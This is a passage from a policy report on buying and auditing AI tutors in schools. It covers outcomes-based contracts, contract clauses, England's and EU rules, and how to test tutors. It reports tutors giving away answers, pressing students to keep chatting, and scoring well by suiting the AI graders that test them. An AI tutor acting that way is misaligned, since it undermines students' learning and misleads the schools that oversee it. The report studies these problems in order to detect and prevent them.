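The Indian trial of supervised practice saw a much larger increase in use, along with large gains in math. Oreopoulos and colleagues worked with 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh that all had access to Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools also got a staff member whose only job was to make the practice sessions work, which included keeping the internet running and setting up accounts. Use rose by about 40 minutes a week, and math scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

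The extra use comes to about 21 hours per student, so each additional hour was associated with a gain of roughly 0.02 SD, about three times the Tennessee figure. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different tests and students, but it suggests that the extra time alone doesn't explain the gain. Supervision may have made each minute more productive, or the students may have had more room to improve because their ordinary lessons were weaker.

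A vendor can't easily put a supervisor in every classroom, and a district that wants supervisors has to pay for them. Without them, heavy use can be very rare. In Utah, only 249 of 8,036 young students at risk of falling behind in reading used an AI tutor called Amira for the recommended time, according to Jacobson.

Software can provide some of the missing structure. In the NUMI trial, the tutor appeared without students having to ask, and the mastery rule gave them a reason to pay attention because they still had to solve the next problem alone. But the tutor's benefit was small a week later.

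## Contract terms, payment and public rules that constrain the deployer

A school district usually pays an AI vendor the same price whether or not students learn from the vendor's tutor. The district could change what it pays for, write terms about the tutor's behavior into the contract, or rely on public rules that apply to every vendor. Districts and governments have tried all three, but rarely to stop an AI tutor from giving away answers.

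### How an outcomes-based contract works

Under an outcomes-based contract, part of the vendor's payment depends on measured student results. Many US districts that use one follow the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Standards of Excellence for Outcome Based Contracting*, written by a nonprofit that promotes the approach. The district and vendor work through four steps:

1. The district picks a group of students with similar needs, such as seventh graders who scored below a certain mark in math.
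2. They agree on a base payment per student, which the vendor receives for supplying the product.
3. They choose two to five outcomes. Each has a test, a threshold, a price for every student who reaches it and a cap on the total. At least 40 percent of the contract's value must depend on these outcomes.
4. They set a minimum amount of use, which the district must secure, and a remedy for students who fall well short of it, for example those below 70 percent of the minimum.

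Suppose a district signs up 500 students for a math tutor at up to $100 each. Four hundred use it enough, but the other 100 don't because their schools never scheduled the practice time.

| Payment | Price per student | Students who qualify | Vendor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base payment | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Midyear benchmark | $10 | 240 | $2,400 |
| Typical growth by the end of the year | $20 | 200 | $4,000 |
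| High growth by the end of the year | $10 | 80 | $800 |
| Remedy for low use | $18 | 100 | $1,800 |
| Total | | | $39,000 |

Under the standards, the district and vendor decide the remedy. Here the district pays the average amount the vendor earned for the other 400 students, which is $18 ($7,200 ÷ 400). The vendor receives a total of $39,000 out of a possible $50,000.

Paying vendors by exam results is attractive for AI tutoring because students take the exam without the tutor. A tutor that hands out answers raises the number of problems students complete but probably not their exam scores. In the Turkish trial, a vendor paid by exam results would have earned more from GPT Tutor than from GPT Base.

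The incentive may still be too weak to change much. If a stronger model brought 5 more students in every 100 over each threshold, the vendor would earn $2 more per student. But in the earlier example of a vendor choosing a model, the stronger one cost about $6.50 more per student per year, so it would have to bring about 16 more students in every 100 over each threshold to pay for itself. Renewals and reputation add to the reward, and cheaper models would reduce the number of extra students needed.

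The vendor also earns money for results that would have happened anyway. If "typical growth" means the median for similar students, about half would reach it without the tutor. In the example exactly half did, so the vendor may have earned $4,000 for making no difference. Choosing students by their low scores makes this worse, because some of them just had a bad day and will tend to do better on the next test without help.

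Chance affects outcome-based payments most when the group of students is small. Santa Ana, California, started with a pilot of 42 students, according to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Research and Insights*. If each student has an even chance of reaching a threshold, anywhere from 15 to 27 could easily do so, and the vendor's payment for that outcome could nearly double through luck alone.

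### What happened in districts that tried it

By the end of 2025, districts had completed 46 of these contracts, worth $28.0 million, according to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026). On average, 42 percent of the money depended on results. Students achieved 56 percent of the contracted outcomes, and vendors earned 70 percent of the results-based money. Districts therefore kept about $3.5 million, or an eighth of the total value. One of these districts, Fresno, California, paid less than the full price for a product called i-Ready in 2024–25 because students missed some of the targets, its procurement director told K-12 Dive, an education news site.

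In the first group of districts to try these contracts with software, between 50 and 95 percent of participating students used the product as much as required, according to Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026). The Center contrasts its 69 percent average with the 5 percent of students who typically use such products as recommended. But districts chose which students participated and got help making sure they practiced, so the contracts may explain only part of the higher use.

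The Center also reports that 2,700 students in Duval County, Florida, used an AI reading program and that heavy users outperformed their peers. This is another, milder case of the 5 percent problem, since 94 percent of the students met the minimum.

Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026) at WestEd, a research organization the Center commissioned, did the most careful evaluation. They compared students who scored just below the cutoff for a program, and so received it, with students who scored just above. The two groups are nearly alike, so a later gap between them is probably due to the program. The method measures the effect only on students near the cutoff.

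Krausen and colleagues hoped to evaluate 10 programs in eight districts but could use this method for only four, according to FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?*. Elsewhere, schools had filled empty tutoring seats with stronger students or failed to get eligible students to attend. One district offered its reading software to every first grader without a perfect kindergarten score.

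Three of the four programs raised achievement. The fourth, an online tutoring program, lasted about two months when it should have run for most of the school year. *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* (Klein, 2026) reported that one of the successful programs, an AI reading tutor, raised the share of second graders who were proficient by 28 percentage points, but older students had no similar gain. A benefit in only one of several grades could be partly due to chance, though 28 points is a large increase.

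Some programs worked under such a contract, but these results don't show that the contract was the reason, because no district used the same product under an ordinary contract for comparison. Each district also received about $80,000 in coaching from the Center. FutureEd points out that the coaching alone could have led schools to hold regular meetings and watch attendance more closely.

That coaching would be too expensive for most AI purchases, since it cost more than three times what the average agency spent on AI in a year. The Center is trying versions that cost less than $10,000 per district, but even those would add a lot to the price of a small contract.

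Few districts tie payment to student results without help. *What's in a Contract?* (Lu, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) covers 123 contracts for instructional products and services. All 19 that districts wrote in the Center's program tied payment to student results, but only 6 percent of the same districts' contracts with other vendors did. Of 25 contracts that the program's vendors signed with other districts, one did. Vendors that accept payment by results in one district evidently don't usually offer it to others, so the buyer has to ask.

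### Gaming the targets and sharing the risk

In 1969, schools in Texarkana, Arkansas, agreed to pay a company for raising students' test scores. Early reports were good, but it then emerged that the company was "teaching to the tests," according to *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity’s Performance Contracting Experiment*, a report by the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress.

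The federal government then ran a much larger experiment in 1970–71, with six companies, 18 school districts and about 27,000 students, and concluded that the companies had done no better than ordinary schools. The GAO thought the experiment too flawed to settle the question, partly because many students in the comparison groups had started at different levels. *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting* (Garfinkel and Gramlich, 1973) adjusted for such problems and also found no great improvement.

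Based on student achievement, the companies had earned an average of 33 percent of the maximum payment. The government then added about $845,000 for lost teaching time and dropped the incentives altogether for some grades. The GAO found little if any relationship between final payments and student achievement for the three companies that had settled by March 1973.

Modern contracts set the remedies in advance, which should prevent some of this bargaining, but a remedy can create its own bad incentive. In the example above, the vendor earns $18 for a student who practices too little, but nothing beyond the base payment for a struggling student who practices enough and reaches no threshold. It would therefore earn more if its weakest students stopped logging in.

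Thresholds also reward vendors for focusing on students who are close to them. Setting several thresholds at different heights reduces this problem. So does fixing the list of students early, which keeps a vendor from replacing those least likely to succeed. For an AI tutor, the choice of test matters most. Some products, such as i-Ready, include both lessons and a diagnostic test. A district that buys both from the same company should use another company's test to decide the payment.

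The usage requirement can bring back the original problem. The Center's standards suggest pass rates, completion rates and active time as signs of good engagement, but a tutor could raise pass and completion rates by giving away answers. A district could instead count minutes of practice and use a test to judge quality.

Vendors object that their pay depends on things the school controls. Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb (2025), in *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting*, interviewed 15 district leaders and representatives of seven tutoring companies, including some who had stayed out of the Center's program. One vendor cited field trips, testing days and a fun fair in the computer lab as examples. Another had met 178 of its 185 targets and used that record to win customers. Large companies can absorb a bad result in one district, but a company with a single big customer might not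 survive it. Some vendors in the WestEd evaluation lost money.

Payment by results is also harder to arrange for new products. A vendor needs earlier studies to know how much learning a given amount of use produces, and Digital Promise says negotiating isn't feasible without them. An AI vendor that rebuilds its tutor every year rarely has such studies for the current version. If districts insisted on payment by results, they might favor older products from larger companies, whether or not those products teach better.

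Payment by results can still make sense for a large purchase, because it gives the vendor a reason to care about learning and the district a reason to schedule the practice. But it works slowly, so a configuration that teaches badly in September may not cost the vendor anything until June.

### Clauses about how the tutor behaves

A district can also regulate the tutor's behavior directly. England's Department for Education has the most detailed list of what a school should expect. Its *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, which the department updated on January 19. In July 2026 Bellwether, a US education nonprofit, published a purchasing guide for state agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) is a policy memo to states and the US Department of Education.

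The table covers seven clauses a district could put in a contract. Most of the organizations in the last column request or recommend terms, which bind a vendor only if a buyer writes them into the contract.

| Clause | Incentive it counters | Who already asks for something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sees the system prompt | Writing instructions that raise usage, since no outsider will read them | US federal agencies, as one way for AI vendors to be transparent |
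| Notice and retesting after changes | Switching to a cheaper model after the sale | Department for Education; Bellwether |
| Locked learning defaults | Giving answers to keep students using the product | Department for Education |
| No advertising or usage-maximizing features | Earning money from attention, or raising logins before a renewal | Department for Education; state privacy laws, for targeted advertising |
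| Access to chat logs | Showing the buyer only flattering figures | Department for Education; Bellwether; Allentown, Pennsylvania |
| Incident reporting | Keeping quiet about failures before a renewal | Federation of American Scientists; Department for Education, for student safety |
| Exit rights | Neglecting the product once a district depends on it | Bellwether |

Neither the Department for Education nor Bellwether asks vendors to show buyers the system prompt. A July 2025 executive order on AI bought by US federal agencies sets a precedent by accepting disclosure of the prompt as one way for a vendor to be open about ideological judgments built into a model.

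A vendor could comply with a disclosure clause and still reveal little, because its software might add instructions in the middle of a chat, or it might fine-tune the model so that no instruction is needed. The clause should cover everything the vendor sends to the model, along with any fine-tuning. Vendors can reasonably object to publishing all this, since competitors could copy it and a prompt like GPT Tutor's contains the answers to the problems. Showing it only to a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement would address most of these objections.

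**Notice and retesting.** Bellwether suggests that states ask how vendors run regression tests when a model or prompt changes. In these tests, the vendor repeats a fixed set of conversations and checks whether the results have got worse. The Department for Education expects vendors to test new versions before release, but its wording concerns safety, so a vendor could comply without checking whether the new model gives away more answers.

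Requiring notice of every change wouldn't work well either. Khan Academy ran an average of about two experiments a week on its tutor, and a district that got a notice for each would soon stop reading them. A more practical rule would require notice when the vendor changes the model, or when an agreed measure such as the leakage rate moves by more than a set amount. The vendor might still miss a change the developer makes without renaming the model, unless the vendor repeats the tests on a schedule.

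A contract clause could require the tutor to open in a mode that withholds full solutions and that only a teacher can switch off. A vendor could comply and still put a separate "research helper" one click away, where students can ask the same questions. The Department for Education anticipated this and wants students to face some friction or need a teacher's approval before they change modes.

Locking a default helps only if the default is good. In the trial described earlier, some students using the strictest Python assistants went back and forth without making progress. A teacher should be able to loosen the setting for a student who is stuck, and the software can record the change.

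A contract can define advertising fairly easily, but vendors can describe almost any usage-maximizing feature as motivation. The Peruvian streaks trial suggests they are sometimes right. A district could allow reminders and streaks tied to completed practice while banning instructions that tell the model to prolong a chat. It should also check whether it would drop a vendor if logins fell, because that would conflict with telling the vendor not to maximize usage.

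**Chat logs.** Dashboards show only what the vendor chose to count, so a district needs the conversations to check whether the model gave away answers. Bellwether adds that districts should settle who owns these logs and what happens to them if another company buys the vendor. A vendor could hand over logs in an unusable format, delete them after a few weeks or leave out the model's hidden instructions. Students' chats can also contain private matters, so giving the district more access reduces students' privacy. Removing names and reading only a sample would limit this harm.

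**Incidents.** The Federation of American Scientists recommends ongoing performance checks and an incident response plan. A vendor that defines incidents narrowly will have few to report. Schools readily recognize a data breach or a violent reply as an incident, but they might not think to include a software update that makes a tutor solve every homework problem for a month. A contract could classify this as an incident by setting a limit on how often the tutor gives away answers.

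**Exit.** A district that can't leave a contract has little power to enforce its other clauses. Bellwether recommends financial disclosures and a plan for moving data if a vendor closes, a realistic concern after AllHere's collapse. These measures don't cover a vendor that stays in business but gets worse, so a district would also want the right to cancel without penalty, and recover part of the fee, if the tutor fails an agreed test. Vendors can weaken exit rights with automatic renewals or large discounts for long terms.

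The guidance documents have different aims, which explains some of the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' memo is mainly about civil rights, privacy and safety. Its examples include a Baltimore County school's security system that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Of its six proposals, the one on monitoring and incidents is the most relevant to tutoring. Another Federation memo, *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure*, recommends tying contracts to student progress.

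Bellwether says more about teaching, and tells states to ask vendors for specific examples of how they prevent instant answers and excessive help. Digital Promise concentrates on payment, use and the division of work between district and vendor, so a district could follow its advice without learning what the tutor tells students. The Southern Regional Education Board, which advises 16 states, published a checklist in 2025 for schools that buy and evaluate AI tools.

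A vendor can easily give a good answer to Bellwether's question about instant answers in an interview. A contract clause is stronger because the vendor can be held to it, but only if someone notices a breach. Lu, Gilbert and colleagues found that many districts' standard contract templates cover legal compliance but not teaching goals, so adding a page to the template might do more than publishing another guide. No study has tested whether any of these seven clauses changes a tutor's behavior or what students learn.

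### England's standards for AI in schools

The January 2026 update made England's standards much more relevant to tutoring. It added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation (Davies, 2026, *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*).

Under the section on cognitive development, vendors should not provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. A product should ask students for a first step or an explanation, start with hints, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt." It should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking and how often it complies. The Department for Education expects vendors to publish a plan for the product's effect on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure.

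The manipulation section rules out flattery, guilt as a motivator, social pressure, and advertising mixed with teaching. It also rules out "designing interactions to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue." Elsewhere, the standards call for time limits that students can't bypass and products that don't change how they respond when a student tries to leave.

Of the two invented prompts for the jacket problem, the usage prompt would fail several of these standards, while the learning prompt would largely pass.

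Some popular products might also have trouble meeting the standards, which discourage names, avatars and characters that suggest a person, except in short role-plays with a teaching purpose. The Khanmigo character seems to conflict with this. Khan Academy's gems might be acceptable, because the standards allow small, transparent rewards with an educational reason. Duolingo's message about giving up on a user would be a poor fit for a classroom in England.

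Evidence for the individual rules is uneven. The Turkish trial supports withholding full solutions by default, but more as a way to prevent harm than to improve teaching. The time limits seem aimed at students who struggle to stop talking to a chatbot, which was not the problem in Tennessee.

The rules also leave vendors room to interpret them. A student who types a random number has arguably made an attempt, and a vendor can claim a teaching purpose for most follow-up questions. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites examples of what the standards would look like in products, for an online resource the university is developing with the Department for Education. Davies suspected in January that many tools in schools didn't yet meet the new standards.

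The standards are guidance, but their sections on filtering and privacy list laws that vendors must obey, such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law. The section on cognitive development lists none, so an English vendor whose AI tutor gives pupils every answer is probably breaking no law. A school can make the standards enforceable by writing them into its contract with the vendor.

### The EU AI Act

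The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only some uses of AI in education. It classes four of them as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- monitoring students for cheating during tests

The list doesn't name tutoring chatbots. One that only explains fractions when asked probably falls outside it. A tutor that grades students' work and uses the grade to choose their next lesson probably falls under the second use, so adding a personalized sequence of problems could turn an unregulated chatbot into a high-risk system. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A tutor that builds a record of each student's abilities may well be profiling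 them.

A vendor of a high-risk system will have to manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A tutor that flatters students and prolongs their chats would seldom fall under that ban. Even the high-risk duties won't require a vendor to show that students learn, though they might help indirectly by giving a school records and a risk assessment to inspect.

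The delay removes a deadline that might have led vendors to produce those documents during the current school year. It helps vendors of adaptive tutors most, and it probably changes nothing for a plain chatbot that gives away answers.

### US privacy law and state rules

US federal law in this area is mostly about protecting students' data. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act applies to schools that receive federal money. It lets a school share student records with a vendor working for it, as long as the school keeps control of how the vendor uses those records.

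The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to companies that collect data from children under 13, but generally not to nonprofits such as Khan Academy. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, has long let schools consent on parents' behalf when a company uses the data only for education. Amended rules tightened the limits on keeping children's data and sharing it with other companies, with a compliance deadline of April 22, 2026.

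The Commission had also considered restricting notifications that urge children to keep using a service, but it left that restriction out of the final rules, along with proposed changes for education technology. The restriction would have addressed usage targets more directly than anything in the amendments. A tutor can solve a child's entire worksheet, delete the chat and share nothing with anyone without violating privacy law.

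State laws go further on advertising. California's student privacy law of 2014, which many states have since imitated, bars school services from targeting advertising at students or selling their information, but it doesn't stop a vendor from showing every student the same advertisement. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. That law is aimed at chatbots that can meet social needs, so most math tutors are probably exempt, and a 40-minute lesson is too short to trigger the reminder anyway.

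States have also begun to regulate schools' use of AI. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, but let districts decide much of the content. States have the most freedom when they act as buyers. Bellwether notes that current federal efforts to override state AI laws exempt state procurement, so a state could require locked defaults or access to logs in any contract it negotiates for its districts.

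The federal government has so far only given advice. On August 20, 2026, the US Department of Education sent states and districts a letter saying that technology should contribute to measurable student outcomes, but left rulemaking to the states and districts, according to EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts* (2026). The letter urges schools to put instructional value ahead of recreational engagement and cites the WestEd evaluation as emerging evidence, according to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *U.S. Department of Education Releases Guidance on Responsible Use of Education Technology* (2026).

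FutureEd reports that under a new Michigan law, schools must use outcomes-based contracts to get money from a $50 million fund for online or virtual tutoring. These contracts make part of the vendor's pay depend on results. If the state also recorded which schools bought the same tutoring under ordinary contracts, researchers could start to separate the effect of the contract from that of the product.

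## Testing the product that students actually use

To enforce contract terms about a tutor's behavior, a district has to test the product its students use. A developer's tests of its model don't cover the vendor's system prompt, filters and other software. Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, points out that Khan Academy gave Khanmigo a separate calculator because GPT-4 was unreliable at arithmetic. GPT-4's arithmetic scores would have made Khanmigo look worse at arithmetic than it was. A vendor's system prompt could also make a model behave worse, in which case the developer's tests would make the product look better than it is.

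The product also changes after the district signs the contract. When Khan Academy replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, Khanmigo gave away far fewer answers before students submitted their own. Another vendor's update in October could make its product give away more answers, and a district that tested the product in spring wouldn't know.

### A paired test

A district or an outside auditor could send the same student messages to the product and to the model it runs on, then compare the replies. Suppose the auditor writes 100 scripts of six messages each. In one, the student gives a wrong answer of $48 to the jacket problem, defends it, asks for the solution, and asks again because "my teacher said you can tell me." The student then gives the right answer and says goodbye. SafeTutors and the sycophancy benchmark could supply ideas for how students might pressure the tutor.

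Graders would record whether the tutor gave away the answer or a key step too early, whether it clearly corrected the mistake, and whether it pressed the student to continue after the student said goodbye.

The auditor should also test the same model with a short prompt written for learning, because the bare model sets a low standard for tutoring. The scores below are invented.

| Conversations out of 100 in which the tutor... | Bare model | Model with a learning prompt | Product in August | Product in November |
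|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave away the answer or a key step too early | 70 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Clearly corrected the mistake | 90 | 92 | 91 | 88 |
| Pressed the student to continue | 15 | 4 | 8 | 36 |

In November, the vendor could truthfully say that its tutor gave away fewer answers than the underlying model did on its own. But with a short prompt, that same model gave away answers less than half as often as the tutor did.

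Using the same scripts each time makes the change easier to detect. Suppose 17 scripts led to a leak in both months, 8 only in August and 28 only in November. If the update had made no difference, the 36 scripts with different results should have split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would then occur by chance only about once in 800 tests. The small drop in corrections could easily be due to chance. The test wouldn't show why the vendor made the change or how much less students learned.

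Models can reply differently to the same message, so the auditor should run each script several times, although new scripts add more information than repeats do. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives a formula that also applies here. It treats n tasks run m times each as equivalent to about nm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between tasks. If ρ is 0.5, running 100 scripts five times each is equivalent to about 167 independent runs.

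The auditor should use ordinary student accounts so that the vendor's filters and defaults apply. The vendor would have to disclose which model it uses. The auditor should also save the bare model's replies in case the developer retires the model.

The auditor should also keep some scripts secret. Kadir revised a rule-based leak checker until it caught every leak in a set of 200 test cases. It then caught none in a new set, where the answers were disguised in various codes. A vendor that knew the scripts could similarly tune its tutor to pass them, perhaps without meaning to cheat.

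### Simulated students and AI graders

If a test uses a fixed script, the student's next message may not fit the tutor's last reply. An AI model playing the student could respond to whatever the tutor writes, but models play students badly.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) compared simulated replies with those of real middle school students in math chats. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one about 2 percent of the time. This rose to only 19 percent when the model was given a summary of how that student had behaved throughout the chat. Real students averaged about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged about eleven even when given an example chat. It also answered correctly more often than real students and went off topic less often. Smaller models trained on real students' messages had a more realistic style but rarely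 made the same errors as the students.

*StudentSim* (2026) reports that teachers have complained that simulated students are too attentive, emotionally flat and inconsistent. A tutor tested with them will probably seem less prone to leaks than it is, because attentive students put less pressure on it. Adak and colleagues also warn that using simulators and AI judges together can be circular, since a tutor can score well by suiting the software that tests it.

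Districts' own chat logs are a better source of test material. An auditor could remove names from the logs and build scripts from messages that make sense after almost any reply, such as "i still dont get it."

AI can then grade the replies cheaply, and some AI graders agree fairly well with people. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), an AI grader's scores for math tutoring had a correlation of 0.73 with human experts' scores, where 1 is perfect. But two AI graders' scores had a correlation above 0.98 with each other, so agreement between AI graders is weak evidence that either is right.

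How closely AI graders match human ones also depends on the quality being graded. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), AI scores had a correlation with experienced tutors' scores of 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was. AI graders also tend to favor their own writing, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes, so a model from the same family as the AI tutor is a poor choice of grader.

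Kadir's results are the most worrying for a leakage test. Three human raters reached a verdict on 236 replies, with a majority finding leaks in 48. The panel of AI judges caught about 5 of those 48 and wrongly flagged about 2 of the other 188. A panel that insensitive would report a 20-point rise in leaks as a rise of about 2 points. The human raters often disagreed with each other, so the panel's true sensitivity is uncertain. Before relying on an AI grader, an auditor should have teachers grade a sample without knowing which version of the tutor wrote each reply.

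### Tools for checking a tutor

Some tools already do part of this work. *AIriskEval-edu Demo* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an explanation for five risks: factual errors, lack of depth, irrelevant material, an unsuitable level and ideological bias. The software gives reasons for its warnings and, for most kinds of warning, highlights the passage that caused it.

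A school can run the smaller of the two graders on its own computer, without sending students' messages to other companies. This grader is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on explanations of 170 school questions. It beat GPT-5.5 on most measures, but the test explanations came from the same collection as its training examples. The explanations imitated six types of teacher, such as rambling or sarcastic ones, so real tutors' mistakes may be harder to spot.

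The larger problem with using the software to test a tutor is that it evaluates one explanation at a time. It might fail a good hint for lacking depth, and it could pass a full solution on all five risks even if that solution left the student nothing to do. Irigoyen and colleagues plan to extend the software to conversations.

Other tools stop a leak before the student sees it. In Kadir's system, the tutor drafts a reply and software checks it for the answer, important intermediate numbers and decisive steps. A second AI model can also check the draft. If the draft fails a check, the student gets a prewritten reply, such as a question about the next step. Only a teacher or the school's settings can authorize a full answer, so a student can't unlock one by claiming to have permission.

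Of the 599 Gemini 3.5 replies described earlier, 181 were leaks according to at least two AI judges. The strictest version reduced that number to zero, but it replaced 581 of the replies, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. In a new test with 480 attempts to extract answers, leaks fell from 42 to 8.

People saw a smaller improvement. In the replies they rated, leaks fell from 32 of 117 without the check to 16 of 119 with it, and helpfulness dropped by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Kadir didn't measure learning. A district considering such a check should test helpfulness as well as leakage, since a tutor that always sends the same prewritten question can leak very little without being much help. The check also records every draft it blocks, so an auditor could see how often the underlying model would have given away an answer.

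Syed's Trusted Educational AI Standard (TEAS) sets four requirements for an AI tutor. The tutor should trace its claims to reliable sources, keep its explanations of basic material consistent after updates, let schools inspect it independently, and teach in ways that make students think. Syed argues that a product should meet all four, because a tutor could give consistent explanations and still do students' homework for them.

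The requirement about updates is a good reason to test repeatedly, but TEAS doesn't yet include a way to measure compliance. It also treats guiding questions as better than direct answers and states no exception for students who have been stuck for a long time. Syed runs an education AI company, Metacog, and discloses the conflict of interest.

The independent review of system prompts that Lin and colleagues propose could also lead to certification. Companies would submit their prompts in confidence. Products that passed could receive a public certificate, and the others would get a report on what to fix. A small district could then benefit from an expert review that it couldn't afford on its own.

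A certificate would have to expire whenever the prompt changed. Reviewers might approve most of the invented usage prompt for the jacket problem, because it never mentions giving away answers. A paired test could detect when the product gives them away, and a prompt review could then help explain why.

### Why trials can't follow every update

None of these checks measures learning, which takes a trial. Researchers often assign whole classes, because a teacher can't easily run two versions of a lesson. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, using the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. For a trial that assigns classes, it is approximately:

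MDE = 2.8 × √{[ρ(1 − R₂²) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R₁²) ÷ n] ÷ [P(1 − P)J]}

J is the number of classes, n is the number of students in each, and P is the share of classes that get the new version. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. R₂² is the share of the variation between classes that earlier information, such as last year's scores, can explain, and R₁² is the same share for variation within classes. The 2.8 comes from the two statistical standards, and should be slightly higher when there are few classes.

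Suppose there are 40 classes of 25 students, half get the new version, ρ is 0.15, and earlier scores explain half the variation at each level. The first bracket is 0.075 + 0.017 = 0.092, and the second is 0.25 × 40 = 10. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.0092, and its square root is about 0.096, so the trial could detect an effect as small as about 0.27 SD. Doubling the class size to 50 would reduce this only to 0.26, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between classes.

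A trial would need about 450 classes, or 11,250 students, to detect an effect of 0.08 SD, which is about the effect of assignment to Khan Academy in the second year of the Tennessee trial. Khan Academy tried roughly 40 changes in five months. Testing that many this way would take 18,000 classes, and the vendor would have changed the tutor many times before the results arrived.

Assigning individual students within each class requires far fewer students, because it removes the differences between classes from the comparison. Under the same assumptions, about 2,100 students would be enough to detect a difference of 0.08 SD. Software can make the assignments automatically, though a student with a strict tutor may copy from a neighbor with a lenient one.

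### Experiments inside learning platforms

ASSISTments, a free math practice platform used by more than 500,000 students and 30,000 teachers each year, has opened its software to outside researchers. *E-TRIALS* (Siedahmed, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets them run randomized trials on the platform without writing code.

In the simplest experiments, a researcher writes a new hint or explanation for existing problems. When a teacher assigns those problems, the platform randomly shows each student either the new version or the best-performing help so far. Researchers must publicly register their study before they receive the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards.

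One review combined 50 of these experiments, with 30,408 students, but many of the studies are small. In a pair of algebra experiments with 246 students, feedback helped those who started out knowing little but not the ones who knew a lot. Most studies also test a particular hint or problem set rather than a whole tutor. Still, the same arrangement could let outsiders compare two AI tutor configurations without the vendor choosing which outcome to measure.

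A vendor can also use experiments to improve its product automatically. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how CK-12, a US nonprofit that offers free online courses, did this with science practice questions. When a student answered incorrectly, the system randomly chose a type of human-written help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or the first letter of the answer. Sometimes it gave no help. The researchers used data from one million students to compare about 43,000 of these options.

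They then had to decide what "best" meant. Success on the second try was easy to measure, but a paragraph containing the answer could raise it without teaching anything that would help later. They also estimated each student's ability from first attempts at every question in the practice session. Help with one question could improve this estimate only by helping students with later ones. The final system maximized:

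reward = 0.4 × success on the second try + 0.6 × estimated ability

The table shows predicted results for 178 biology questions on which the choice of help clearly affected the ability estimate.

| What the system tried to improve | Right on the second try (%) | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random help) | 50.1 | 0.146 |
| Success on the second try | 67.2 | 0.250 |
| Estimated ability | 60.6 | 0.332 |
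| The combined reward | 63.7 | 0.332 |

Focusing on the second try would have given up nearly half the possible gain in ability, though the exact loss is uncertain because the ability figures have margins of about ±0.11. The final system gave no help on about 5 percent of multiple-choice biology questions.

Schmucker and colleagues compared the system with randomly chosen help in more than 166,000 live practice sessions. The system did better in all six science courses. In biology, the share of sessions in which students reached ten correct answers rose from 67.6 to 71.2 percent.

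CK-12 therefore optimized a much closer measure of learning than minutes or logins. But it measured every outcome within the same practice session, so students might have forgotten the material a week later. The system also chose to reveal the first letter of the answer for about a third of fill-in-the-blank and short-answer biology questions, which suggests that the reward still favored giving away part of the answer.

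The better measure also needed much more data. The choice of help made a clear difference to second-try success on about 70 percent of questions, but to estimated ability on only 11 percent. When there was too little data to optimize the combined reward, the system fell back on second-try success. A vendor with 10,000 students would have to rely on second-try success most of the time, or test broader choices, such as whether hints should come before explanations.

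### Short-run measures that predict later results

A short-run measure is useful only if it predicts what students will know months later. Online platforms have a similar problem, because they run most experiments for a few weeks but care about results over a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

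The experts agreed that long-run effects usually go in the same direction as short-run ones. In a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 percent of the time. The exceptions often involved quality. Facebook turned off some of its measures against clickbait for a group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, their time on the site fell at first but was higher after a year.

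Netflix's result compares the same kind of measure at two different times, so it gives schools only mild reassurance about vendors that use practice scores to predict exam results. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base raised practice scores but lowered exam scores.

Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a desired outcome than an early version of that outcome. For an AI tutor, the early version would be a short test that students take without AI, perhaps a week after the lesson. It should include some new problems, since students may remember the practiced ones without understanding them.

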